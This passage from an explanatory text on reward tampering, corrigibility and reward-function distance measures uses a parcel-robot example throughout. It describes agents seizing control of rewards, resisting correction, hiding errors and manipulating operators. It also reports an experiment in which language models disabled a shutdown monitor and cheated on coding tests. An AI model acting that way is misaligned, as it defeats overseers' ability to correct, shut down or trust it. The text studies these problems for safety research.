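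Taking control of its rewards can be an agent's better choice even if it thinks the reward itself is unlikely to be the goal. Suppose the parcel robot can take control in one step and then receive 10 at every step, for a return of 90. Taking control is worth 90 if the reward itself is the goal and 0 if people care only about deliveries. A delivery is worth 9 either way, so the robot does better by taking control if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the reward is the goal. It can compare these values because both explanations of the goal have to match the rewards it has already received, which gives them a common scale.

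Harmless edits, such as tripling every reward or applying shaping, don't remove the ambiguity, because both explanations fit the new rewards as well as they fitted the old ones. Designers could instead try to make the agent strongly favour the intended explanation from the start, but then it wouldn't be learning from the rewards alone.

The earlier paper *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020) explains that the consequences could be severe because an agent that took over the world and neutralised everyone who could interfere could give itself the maximum reward from then on. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that under two assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for growing food. This prediction depends on much more than the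 ambiguity, because the agent must also be able to win such a conflict and find it worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and their concerns about them. One is to make the agent short-sighted. If the parcel robot's discount factor were 0.3 instead of 0.9, it would tamper only if breaking in took a single step, because "short" gives it a reward of 4 immediately. But it would also stop going to Midway for the better delivery. Other remedies include training agents to imitate people, making them averse to risk, and having them infer goals from people's behaviour.

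Everitt and Hutter propose a different remedy. Their agent keeps two sets of beliefs, one about which rewards it will observe and one about which utility function is true. It may take an action only if both sets predict the same rewards in every state that could result.

Suppose the robot knows that delivering the parcel to one of two people, Ana or Ben, has a utility of 1, but it doesn't know which and considers both equally likely. If it delivers to Ana, it expects to observe a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. This matches its beliefs about the true utility, so it is allowed to deliver to her. If it keeps the parcel and fixes its sensor at 1, it is certain to observe a reward of 1. But an undelivered parcel has a utility of 0 under both possibilities, so the expected reward conflicts with the expected utility and the robot is not allowed to do this.

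Without this restriction, the agent takes every observed reward of 1 as proof that the state was worth 1, even if it faked the reward, so it is no better than an ordinary reward-maximiser. Everitt and Hutter prove that, with the restriction, the agent's expected score depends only on the state of the world and its present beliefs about utility. The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor, and how to guarantee this is an open problem.

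### Does a trained agent want reward?

So far, the agents that maximise reward do so by assumption. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally won't produce such agents. If a robot gets rewards for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise trash, approach it and put it away. The trained robot need not represent the reward or care about it.

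The policy-gradient methods used to train many neural networks illustrate this. After the agent takes action a and receives reward r, a simple version changes the network's parameters in proportion to

r × ∇ ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of the action and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to increase what follows it. A positive reward makes the action more likely. Nothing in the formula requires the network to predict rewards or compare plans by them. If the robot never tampers during training, no reward for tampering ever changes its parameters.

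The formula also suggests another possible outcome of wireheading. Suppose the reward is a constant c for every action in a single-step task. The average change is then

c × Σ π(a) ∇ ln π(a) = c × ∇ Σ π(a) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Once the reward is the same whatever the agent does, training no longer pushes it in any direction on average. It may simply keep its existing habits, without becoming passive or trying to survive.

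Turner's reply undermines the inference that an agent trained with rewards chooses plans for the reward they bring. It doesn't apply to agents such as AIXI, which maximise predicted reward by design. It also doesn't show that training is safe if an agent happens to find a way to tamper. A robot that receives a reward of 100 for tampering and 9 for delivering will become more likely to tamper, even if it never wanted reward.

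Critics also dispute how many algorithms the reply covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. This argument is strongest for agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to search for plans with high predicted reward.

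Many agents fall between these cases. As *Reward Function Design* explains, an agent trained with a critic generally judges complex plans by the critic's estimates of future reward, not by the true reward function. The two tend to agree in familiar situations but can differ in new ones, which inventive plans create. A critic trained only on honest deliveries might give a low score to rewriting the reward function, even though rewriting it would bring more reward. The same critic might give a high score to the old photograph, because it looks like a successful delivery.

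Another argument is that more capable agents will come closer to wanting reward itself, because seeking reward works in every training task, while a narrower goal such as collecting trash works in only a few. But an agent could also do well with a collection of narrower goals, so the argument shows only that training could produce a reward-seeker. Experiments on language models can test which happens in practice.

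## Should an agent ever be indifferent to an edit that changes its behaviour?

A realistic agent judges every edit by its current reward function, so if that function is wrong, the agent has a reason to resist edits that would correct it.

Suppose the parcel robot's operators learn that everything it delivers from Midway goes to the wrong building. They want it to use the short route, so they write a new reward function that gives 2 for "short" and 0 for everything else. Under its current reward function, the robot expects 9 without the edit and 4 with it. It will refuse the edit if it can, and it also has a reason to hide the misdeliveries.

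*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. The agent must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it may build other agents only if they are corrigible too. The simplest case is a button that shuts the agent down. The philosopher Thornley reduces this case to three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

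Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for blocking its shutdown button would still gain by avoiding shutdown, so it would look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown.

### Paying the agent for the change

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives a formula for removing the incentive. If an agent has reward function R₀ and policy π₀, and we want to switch it to R₁ and π₁, we pay it

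V(R₀|π₀) − V(R₁|π₁)

when the change happens. V(R|π) is the return the agent expects from R if it follows π.

Assume that the robot adds up the rewards it will receive, whichever function produces them. At Start it expects 9 under its present function and 2 under the replacement, so the payment is 7. If the change has probability p, the robot's expected return is

(1 − p) × 9 + p × (2 + 7) = 9.

Since p makes no difference, the robot won't give up anything to raise or lower it. With a payment of 5, the robot would have only 7 after the change and would give up as much as 2 to prevent it. With a payment of 10, it would have 12, so it would try to bring the change about. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent in this position might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the button.

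The compensating reward depends on where the robot is. At Midway it expects 10 for delivering. Under the new function it would go back and take "short", which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the compensating reward there has to be 10 − 1.8 = 8.2.

Whether the agent is indifferent also depends on how it values the future. A realistic robot uses its present reward function, so it would still count "short" as worth 4 after the change. If that function counts the payment, 5 is enough to make the robot indifferent, and 7 would make it seek the change.

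Armstrong had proposed the idea earlier, in *Utility indifference* (2010), for an AI whose goals people don't fully understand. In his example, someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against them. If the AI scores being blown up as highly as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan, so it will probably leave the detonator alone.

### Later choices and common units

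Once the robot has received the payment of 7, "short" brings its total to 9, and "long" followed by "deliver" leaves it at 7. The one-time payment adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice. Before the change, however, the robot's actions can affect the size of the payment, and this causes most of the method's problems.

The payment must be in the same units as the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the new function by ten doesn't change what the robot does under it, but it raises the function's value from 2 to 20. The correct payment is then 9 − 20 = −11. If the payment stayed at 7, the robot would get 27 from the change and seek it. Shaping can also change the correct payment. A potential of −20 at Start raises the new function's value to 22, so the payment must be −13. An edit that doesn't change what the agent does under either function can still give it a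 reason to seek or avoid the switch between them, unless we recalculate the payment.

The calculation must also use the agent's own beliefs, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Suppose the robot wrongly expects 11 from its present function. A compensating reward of 7 would leave it 2 short by its own estimate, so it would need 9. But if it learns from experience, it may then discover that being changed brings 11 while carrying on brings only 9, and so learn to seek the change.

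### Wristbands at a concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate three uses of indifference with a robot at a concert venue. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can guess whether a customer is an adult from their looks with two-thirds accuracy. At the door, it can give the customer an "adult" wristband, refuse one, or check their ID, which reduces its reward by 1. If it doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a person will, and that person corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1. Later, the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving one without.

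The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. This brings an average of 0.99 per customer, compared with 0.50 for going by looks.

The designers want an event-dependent reward at the bar, one that depends on who is an adult but gives the robot no reason to hand out wristbands. One method makes the reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs. Another counts drinks only for customers whose ID a person has checked, rewarding the robot if the ID was valid and penalising it if it wasn't. The robot can't influence these facts, so under either method it serves the customers it believes are adults. The second method also keeps actual people in control instead of relying on a hypothetical, as the first does.

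Effective disbelief makes an agent act as though some event could never happen. Suppose the robot gets a constant reward c whenever nobody else checks the ID. Its expected reward is

0.99c + 0.01 × (expected reward if a person checks).

The robot can affect only the second part, so it behaves as though a person always checks. Suppose a customer looks underage and has a 1/3 chance of being an adult. Under the original rewards, giving this customer a wristband is worth about 0.99 and refusing is worth 0. If a check is certain, giving the wristband is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and refusing is still worth 0, so the robot refuses.

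In a seamless transition, the agent pursues one reward function up to a certain time and another afterwards, with a compensatory reward in between. A customer with a wristband will be worth 1 at the bar, so the robot receives a compensatory reward of -1 as it changes jobs. For a customer without one, it receives 0. The robot therefore gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands, and at the door it considers only the rewards for working there.

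### Interruptions during learning

People sometimes want to pause an agent without changing its reward function. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more important ones from outside. When it rains, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn from this to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

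"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a safely interruptible agent as one that learns to act as though no more interruptions will come. In one of the paper's examples, with a discount factor γ of 0.5, the better job has a return of 2 without interruptions and the other job has a return of 1.8. If people interrupt the better job at least half the time, its return falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that plans for interruptions then chooses the other job, while a safely interruptible agent keeps choosing the better one.

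Q-learning already has this property if interruptions leave it enough chances to explore, because its updates don't depend on which action people force it to take next. SARSA's updates do depend on that action, but a small modification fixes this. Armstrong's formula gives the same result for Q-learning. The compensation is zero because the reward function doesn't change and the agent's estimates don't depend on the policy it actually follows.

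This doesn't solve the problem for an agent that understands what an off switch does. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that Q-learning is easy to interrupt because it can't represent the possibility of an interruption. A more capable agent probably could, and the result doesn't cover agents that can rewrite their own code.

### No reason to prepare

An agent that is indifferent to a change also has no reason to prepare for it. Suppose the parcel robot sends out an automatic cart to help. The robot can fit the cart with a receiver so that the cart will obey new instructions too, but this reduces the robot's reward by 0.1. Without the receiver, the cart will carry on after the change and do damage that the new reward function scores at −50.

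| | Without receiver | With receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Return if there is no change | 9 | 8.9 |
| Return under the new function after a change | −50 | 2 |
| Payment | 59 | 6.9 |
| Total after a change | 9 | 8.9 |

The compensating reward offsets the damage, so the robot keeps the 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small that amount is and however large the damage. For the same reason, the agent won't give up any reward to keep its shutdown mechanism when it rewrites its code.

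The payment rule isn't stable either. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete it without losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new function. If the rule subtracted 99% of that value, the parcel robot would get 9 − 1.98 = 7.02 from the rule and 2 from the new function, for a total of 9.02. The extra 0.02 gives it a reason to keep the rule, but also a small reason to seek the change if the timing isn't fixed.

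*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses an alternative called causal indifference. The agent plans for both possible instructions with fixed weights and ignores any effect it might have on which one it gets. With equal weights, leaving out the receiver scores 9 − 50 = −41 and fitting it scores 8.9 + 2 = 10.9, so the robot fits it. But the robot still has no reason to tell its operators about the misdeliveries, and without that information they may never give the instruction.

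### Bets and side deals

Soares and colleagues describe a stranger problem. An agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The compensation for shutdown equals what the agent expects to get if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the compensation is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it then expects 10 whichever way the coin lands.

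This happens because the compensation averages over coin tosses that the agent can tie to the button. Armstrong's 2010 formula compares only worlds with the same history up to the event. If the coin lands first, the compensation after tails is based on 0, and the arm gains nothing. The timing therefore matters, and designers would have to decide when to calculate the compensation for every fact that the agent could link to its own correction.

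Ordinary bets are harder to rule out. Before the change, a compensated agent acts exactly as if the change won't happen. Suppose someone offers the parcel robot a bet in which it gains 0.01 if its reward function stays the same and loses 100 if the function changes. The robot accepts, even if the change is almost certain, because the compensation would cover the loss.

Indifferent agents can also exploit one another. In *Indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines two self-driving cars practising for a race on a track with patches of ice. If a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it. The other car then learns to force it onto the ice, which raises the other car's chance of winning from 40% to 100%. The solution is to correct both cars' rewards, by +0.6 for the car that loses its chance and −0.6 for the one that gains. A commenter on the post notes that this requires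 knowing a lot about every agent, and that a new agent could upset the balance.

### Learning a goal without steering it

We can make an agent uncertain about a fixed goal and let it treat corrections as evidence, instead of compensating it for new goals. Suppose a parcel belongs to one of two flats, and the robot considers them equally likely. Delivering to the right flat has a return of 9, and delivering to the wrong one has a return of 0. Guessing has an expected return of 4.5. Taking one step to ask the operators first raises this to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, where 0.9 is the discount for the extra step. The robot therefore has a reason to seek correction, which a compensated robot never has.

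The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, applies this to shutdown. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, it works only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the person's decision is a good enough guide to what the agent should do. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Letting a person decide is worth 6 − 10e on average, where e is the person's chance of error, so the agent should defer if e is below 40%. If the agent is 99% sure that the plan is good, it will defer only if e is below 1%. An overconfident agent may therefore ignore the person who could correct it. Even a well-calibrated agent might disable the switch if it can get the same information elsewhere.

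An agent that learns its goal may also try to influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if doing so reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable.

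A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. This doesn't always stop the agent from manipulating its reward. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded for the other side's victory. Each reward function is still equally likely, so the average is the same, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

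The stronger condition is that the learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that what the agent learns depends only on facts about the environment that it can't change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't influence the function if someone wrote it an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent could write it itself. We can remove this influence by telling the agent to use what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

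In the rocks-and-diamonds world, Everitt and colleagues find that an agent that trusts the user's information and learns from it directly goes to the user as soon as possible. But an agent that wants information might interrogate people by force. It might also ignore a correct update because its assumptions about people are wrong, or because the update wouldn't have happened in the hypothetical case. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. Designers therefore have to get much of the learning process right in advance, although corrections are most useful for mistakes they didn't foresee.

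### Which edits should an agent accept?

One possible rule is that an agent should be indifferent only to harmless edits. This rule protects a good reward function from accidents, thieves and careless operators, but it protects a bad one just as well. The rule makes sense only if we trust the reward function more than the people who might change it, and we rarely do with a new system.

A second rule is to accept any edit from an authorised source. *Corrigibility Transformation* builds a reward function for this. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, and its reward for an action is the return it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose that for the parcel robot, going straight to work is worth 9, cutting off the update channel first is worth 8.1, and the bonus is 0.1. Going straight to work while accepting updates then earns 9.1, the highest reward available.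 The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal.

The paper includes an experiment with three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When their goal was to pass the tests and they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated about 92% of the time, so accepting correction didn't make them behave well in the meantime. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on such rewards would do.

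Under this rule, it matters a lot who has authority, because the same channel that lets people fix a mistake would let them turn a useful system to private ends. The agent also plans as though it will refuse every update, so it has little reason to prepare for one. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist correction, but designers must first be able to list the actions that would create such agents.

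A third position is that the agent should want to remain correctable. Soares and colleagues' definition leans this way, since it says the agent should repair a broken button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch strictly above the task. With that ranking, the parcel robot would fit the receiver whatever the effect on its task. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent which puts preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else could waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down.

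Wanting to be correctable is also different from wanting to be corrected. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building agents whose goal is to be shut down, partly because an agent that escaped control would then switch itself off instead of doing harm. The main objection is that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it seems, but an agent that wanted its reward function edited would have the same incentive to manipulate people, and its operators could no longer treat its mistakes as reliable evidence of what needs correcting.

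## How can one measure whether two reward functions differ in a way that matters?

The theorems so far classify edits as harmless or harmful. That is enough when someone writes the edit by hand, but a reward function learned from data will almost always differ from the intended one by more than a harmless edit. We therefore need to know how much the difference matters.

### Why subtraction misleads

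The size of the difference between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether the difference matters. The obvious way to calculate it is to subtract one function from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The parcel robot's rewards for "short", "long", "deliver" and "return" are 4, 0, 10 and 0. Tripling them gives a difference of 21.5, and so does multiplying them by −1, because both edits change each reward by twice its original size. But tripling the rewards leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, while multiplying them by −1 reverses all its preferences. The figure can also be far too small. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that we can bring a reward function and its opposite as close together as we like by shrinking them both.

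We could instead train an agent on the learned reward function and see how well it does by the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. A good result can also be misleading. Suppose the user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned function ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

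### EPIC

The main alternatives all follow the same three steps. First we canonicalise each reward function, which means converting it to a standard form that certain harmless edits don't affect. Then we rescale the results to a common size and measure the distance between them.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its standard form is

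C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + expected value of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

In the brackets, A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution. Shaping has no effect because the changes it makes cancel out. If the potential of s rises by 1, the reward R(s, a, s′) falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. If the potential of s′ rises by 1, the first term rises by γ and the second falls by γ. The last term removes what is left of the average potentials.

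EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is 0 when they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying either reward function by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

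The formula contains no transition probabilities, so EPIC compares reward functions across environments. In one example, two reward functions for a 3×3 grid have the same best policy if the agent never slips. On a slippery grid, one of them makes it worth taking a longer route to avoid a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, whereas a rollout on the grid without slipping would show no difference.

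EPIC also comes with a bound on regret, the return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. If an agent follows the best policy for R₂ when the true reward function is R₁, its regret is at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖ is the size of R₁. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the agents do: at every time step, no transition may be more than K times as likely under either best policy as it is in the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid of 100 squares and four moves that is 40,000, so the bound shows that regret disappears as D goes to 0 but rarely gives a useful figure.

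In practice EPIC did much better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions for a simulated maze in four ways and measured their distances from the true reward function. They then trained agents on the learned functions, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances below use transitions recorded from random actions, and the returns are calculated with the true reward function.

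| How the reward function was obtained | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

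### DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

EPIC pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for transitions that could never happen. A learned reward function, unlike a hand-written one, may not give sensible values for these transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing in the training data resembles this, so the learned reward for it is close to arbitrary.

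Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps EPIC's second step but changes the standard form to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + expected value of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Now S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′, and shaping still cancels out. We need a model of the environment to sample these states, and that model can be learned.

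Wulfe and colleagues tested a simulation where an agent steers between bouncing balls. They built a reward function that equals a shaped version of the true one for possible transitions and returns random noise for impossible ones. The built function and the true one are equivalent for an agent, which never makes an impossible transition. The DARD distance between them was 0, but the EPIC distance was 0.64. EPIC also ranked two learned reward functions for a simulated robot arm in the wrong order. It placed the one learned from comparisons slightly closer to the truth (0.165) than the one learned from reward labels (0.182), although an agent trained on the first had a return of 33 and an agent trained on the second had a return of 82. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the first and 0.050 for the second.

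DARD also has weaknesses. Wulfe and colleagues found that it mostly measures noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as happens when a robot moves in very small time steps. They also don't prove a bound on regret. The last term can still involve impossible transitions, because S″ is reachable from s′ but not necessarily from S′. Skalse and colleagues use this to construct two reward functions that agree on every possible transition but have a positive DARD distance.

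### STARC

Neither EPIC nor DARD ignores successor redistribution. Both count the earlier edit, +2 when Ana answers the door and −2 when Ben does, as a difference, although it is harmless at even odds. This makes sense for EPIC, since the odds might change. But large, irrelevant rewards can then hide a difference that matters. Suppose the edit were +1,000 and −1,000. Ringing the bell would still be worth 5 on average, and the locker 6. Now suppose a second function is identical except that the locker is worth 4. The best action changes from the locker to the bell, but EPIC puts the two functions very close together because the rewards for Ana and Ben dominate the correlation.

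STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures that avoids this. The standard form must be the same for two reward functions exactly when they differ only by shaping and successor redistribution. The simplest one that Skalse and colleagues offer is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = expected value of [R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)],

where S′ is the next state that the environment produces and Vπ is the value function of some fixed policy π. Any policy will do, provided that we use the same one for both functions. The result is the advantage of each action under π, which neither shaping nor successor redistribution changes.

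We then divide each standard form by its size, leaving it unchanged if it is zero everywhere, and take the distance between the two results. Skalse and colleagues allow several ways to measure size and distance. With ordinary Euclidean length and distance, the result ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, which follows from Skalse and Abate's theorem on edits that preserve the whole ranking.

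### Distances for the parcel robot

Let the fixed policy be "short" at Start and "deliver" at Midway. This isn't the best policy, and it doesn't need to be. Under the original rewards, Start then has a value of 4 and Midway a value of 10, so the standard form is:

- short: 4 − 4 = 0
- long: 0 − 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5
- deliver: 10 − 10 = 0
- return: 0 − 10 + 0.9 × 4 = −6.4

The task ends as before, and the robot receives nothing afterwards. The size of (0, 5, 0, −6.4) is √(25 + 40.96) ≈ 8.12, and dividing by it gives (0, 0.62, 0, −0.79). The plain bonus of 4.5 for going to Midway changes only the second number, to 9.5. Rescaling (0, 9.5, 0, −6.4) gives (0, 0.83, 0, −0.56), and the distance between the two rescaled forms is √(0.21² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.31. The table gives the results for this and other edits.

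| Edit | Result of subtraction | Standard form before rescaling | STARC distance | Best policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple every reward | 21.5 | (0, 15, 0, −19.2) | 0 | delivers |
| Shaping with Φ(Midway) = 5 | 8.4 | (0, 5, 0, −6.4) | 0 | delivers |
| Add 1 to every step | 2.0 | (0, 5.9, 0, −5.5) | 0.16 | delivers |
| Add 1.2 to every step | 2.4 | (0, 6.08, 0, −5.32) | 0.19 | shuttles |
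| Plain bonus of 4.5 for "long" | 4.5 | (0, 9.5, 0, −6.4) | 0.31 | shuttles |
| Raise "short" from 4 to 8 | 4.0 | (0, 1, 0, −2.8) | 0.32 | delivers |
| Reward of 1 for every step | 9.6 | (0, 0.9, 0, 0.9) | 1.50 | shuttles |
| Multiply by −1 | 21.5 | (0, −5, 0, 6.4) | 2 | shuttles |

Adding 1 to the reward at every step gives a positive distance even though delivering is still best, because STARC compares the whole ranking of policies. Originally "short" has a return of 4 and shuttling forever has 0. With the extra 1 per step, "short" has 5 and shuttling has 10, so their order reverses.

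EPIC could miss this edit. If we add the same number to every reward in its formula, the additions cancel. That is correct for a task that never ends, which the theory assumes. But someone who computes EPIC only from steps recorded before the task ends would also get a distance of 0 for the extra 1.2 per step, even though that edit stops the deliveries.

The table also shows that distance alone doesn't tell us whether the best policy changes. The bonus for "long" and the higher reward for "short" are about equally far from the original, but only the bonus does harm. Because only the numbers for "long" and "return" vary, we can draw each reward function as an arrow in two dimensions. The STARC distance depends only on the angle between two arrows. Turning the original arrow by 10° in one direction makes the robot shuttle, while it takes 38° in the other direction before "short" becomes the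 best choice.

The figures also depend on the choice of fixed policy. If we had used "long" and "deliver", the plain bonus would have a distance of 0.58. So we can compare distances from the same STARC measure, but a figure such as 0.3 has no meaning by itself.

### What STARC guarantees

Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) for its expected return under R₂. Suppose an agent moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that its loss under R₁ is limited:

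J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The constant U depends on the environment and the STARC measure, but not on the reward functions. The STARC bound covers any change of policy that R₂ favours, including a move between two mediocre ones, whereas EPIC's bound covers only the best policies. The STARC bound also states the loss as a share of the largest possible loss. In the example with Ana and Ben, choosing the wrong action loses only 1, but that is the most any choice could lose.

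There is also a bound in the other direction. For some other constant L, there are always two policies for which the loss is at least L × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d. A large STARC distance therefore means that some change of policy favoured by R₂ does harm under R₁. Skalse and colleagues show that any two measures with both bounds are within constant factors of each other, so in this sense no other measure is fundamentally better.

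The constants can be large, though. Adding 1.2 to the reward at every step gives a reward function only 0.19 away from the original, but it reduces the robot's return from 9, the highest possible, to 0, the lowest. U therefore has to be more than 5 for the bound to hold in this task.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the measures track regret on average by comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC in the standard form above. The results also depended on how the later steps were done. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one alternative version of these steps reduced EPIC's to 0.052.

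In a second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues couldn't compute STARC exactly, so they estimated it by sampling. A shaped version of the true reward function should have been at distance 0 from the original but came out at 0.90. A random function came out at 1.38, and the negative of the true function at 1.71, where the exact value is 2. The estimates put the three functions in the right order, but one couldn't tell from the distance of 0.90 that the shaping was harmless.

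### Measuring with few samples

Sampling also causes problems for EPIC and DARD. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, while an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these transitions. If we only have recorded rewards, most of the averages in EPIC's formula are missing most of their terms.

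They tested this on eight states whose rewards differed only by random shaping, so the standard form should have been the same every time. It was the same when all transitions were recorded, but EPIC's result had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing. Their own measure, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four more averages to the formula, chosen so that shaping cancels and the data are likely to contain most of the transitions used. SRRD varied less than EPIC in this test.

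Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC defeats the purpose of these measures, which is to avoid the computation needed to train agents. STARC requires the value function of a policy, and computing that can take nearly as much computation as training. The objection is fair for anyone comparing hundreds of reward functions, since each needs its own value function. But the policy stays fixed, so STARC avoids the search for a better policy, which made the rollout method hard to interpret when it failed.

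### A formal definition of reward hacking

The usual worry about a learned reward function is that an agent will improve its score while doing worse at the real task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

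Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. One function may still rank two policies equally where the other ranks one higher.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the robot's reward function counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner disagrees. Ignoring small differences in the rooms' values can also go wrong. A reward of 1 for each room is fine if the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the owner then prefers a clean kitchen to the other two rooms together.

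Those examples assume that the robot never acts at random. Once we allow random policies, even the first pair is hackable. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, it scores 0.5 by its own function and 0.5 by the owner's. If it always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0 by its own function and 1 by the owner's.

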